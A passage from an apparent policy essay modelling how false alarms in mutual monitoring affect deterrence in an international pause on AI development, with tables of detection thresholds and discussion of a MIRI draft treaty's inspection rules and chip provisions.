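With f = 10%, this is 2.35 instead of 2.5. A country that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating, so the detection needed for deterrence rises from about 32% (0.7/2.2) to about 39% (0.85/2.2). The most each country will spend on monitoring also falls, from 1.5 to 1.35. The agreement has to get more detection from less money, which is possible only while the response window is longer.

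| Chance that a false finding ends the pause, f | Detection needed | Shortest workable window (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 35% | 8.2 | About 13 |
| 10% | 39% | 9.8 | About 8 |
| 20% | 45% | 13.6 | Cannot start |

The new dates are interpolated from Gan's catch-up times. At f = 20%, the agreement needs a window of 13.6 months, but the longest available is 12. It could begin only if f were about 16% or lower.

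Instruments as unreliable as those in the worked example would fall far short of this. If two countries reviewed each other quarterly for 36 months, with an α of 0.05 per review, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 71%. To keep that probability at 10%, they would need an α of about 0.004.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative, and the dates are sensitive to both.
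- The risk of a false finding stays the same however closely the countries monitor each other and however much of the pause is left. More monitoring would probably produce more false findings, which would make deterrence harder still.
- A false finding ends the pause for good.
- False findings affect only countries that comply. If they stopped cheats equally often, the detection needed would stay at 32%, and the last month would be about 16 with f = 10% and 12 with f = 20%.
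- Both governments restart after every finding, even if they doubt it.

The last of these is the hardest to believe. With these payoffs, a country gains by restarting only if it thinks its partner is more than 79% likely to be guilty, because it loses 1.5 by abandoning an innocent partner and only 0.4 by waiting while a guilty one breaks out. But as in Green and Porter's cartel, if deterrence works, every finding of a violation is a false alarm, so the country would lose by restarting. The firms in the cartel could rely on a short price war, but here a short response may be useless against a real breakout, and a permanent one ends the agreement.

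### Forgiving after an inquiry

In the extended model with f = 10%, if each country ignores a third of all findings at random, fewer false findings end the pause, but more breakouts succeed. The shortest workable window rises from 9.8 to about 13 months, so the agreement couldn't start. Random generosity did well in the repeated game, but it fails here because it doesn't distinguish false findings from real breakouts.

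Suppose instead that the accused country can answer questions. As in the earlier example of clarification, it clears itself after four out of five false findings, while a cheater explains away one true finding in ten. The shortest workable window then falls to about 8.3 months, and cooperation can last until about month 13 instead of month 8. But if the inquiry delays the response by more than about a month and a half, the lost time outweighs the benefit. A government could reduce the delay by preparing to restart while it waits for answers.

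*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has deadlines short enough for a situation in which one missed violation could be decisive. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Until the site opens, officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

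The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 per year in each country. That would be enough to check the ten or so innocent buildings flagged in the earlier search for one secret site among 1,000. But an inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Unless the accused state had to abstain, either could block an inspection of its own territory.

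The proposed treaty is strict. It treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than developers used for some models available in 2025. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Yet a state could file a complaint if another member misused these protective actions. The proposal acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

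Another way to make forgiveness safer is to give countries more time to respond to a violation. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their AI chips under supervision, and acknowledges the objection that this leaves too little time to stop a country that breaks out. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft rejects this option so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI, and on the grounds that inspectors can verify how countries use the chips. If inspectors make too many mistakes, the case for giving up the chips is stronger. With ten years' warning, a government could let a doubtful finding pass and still have about 40 quarterly reviews to change its mind.
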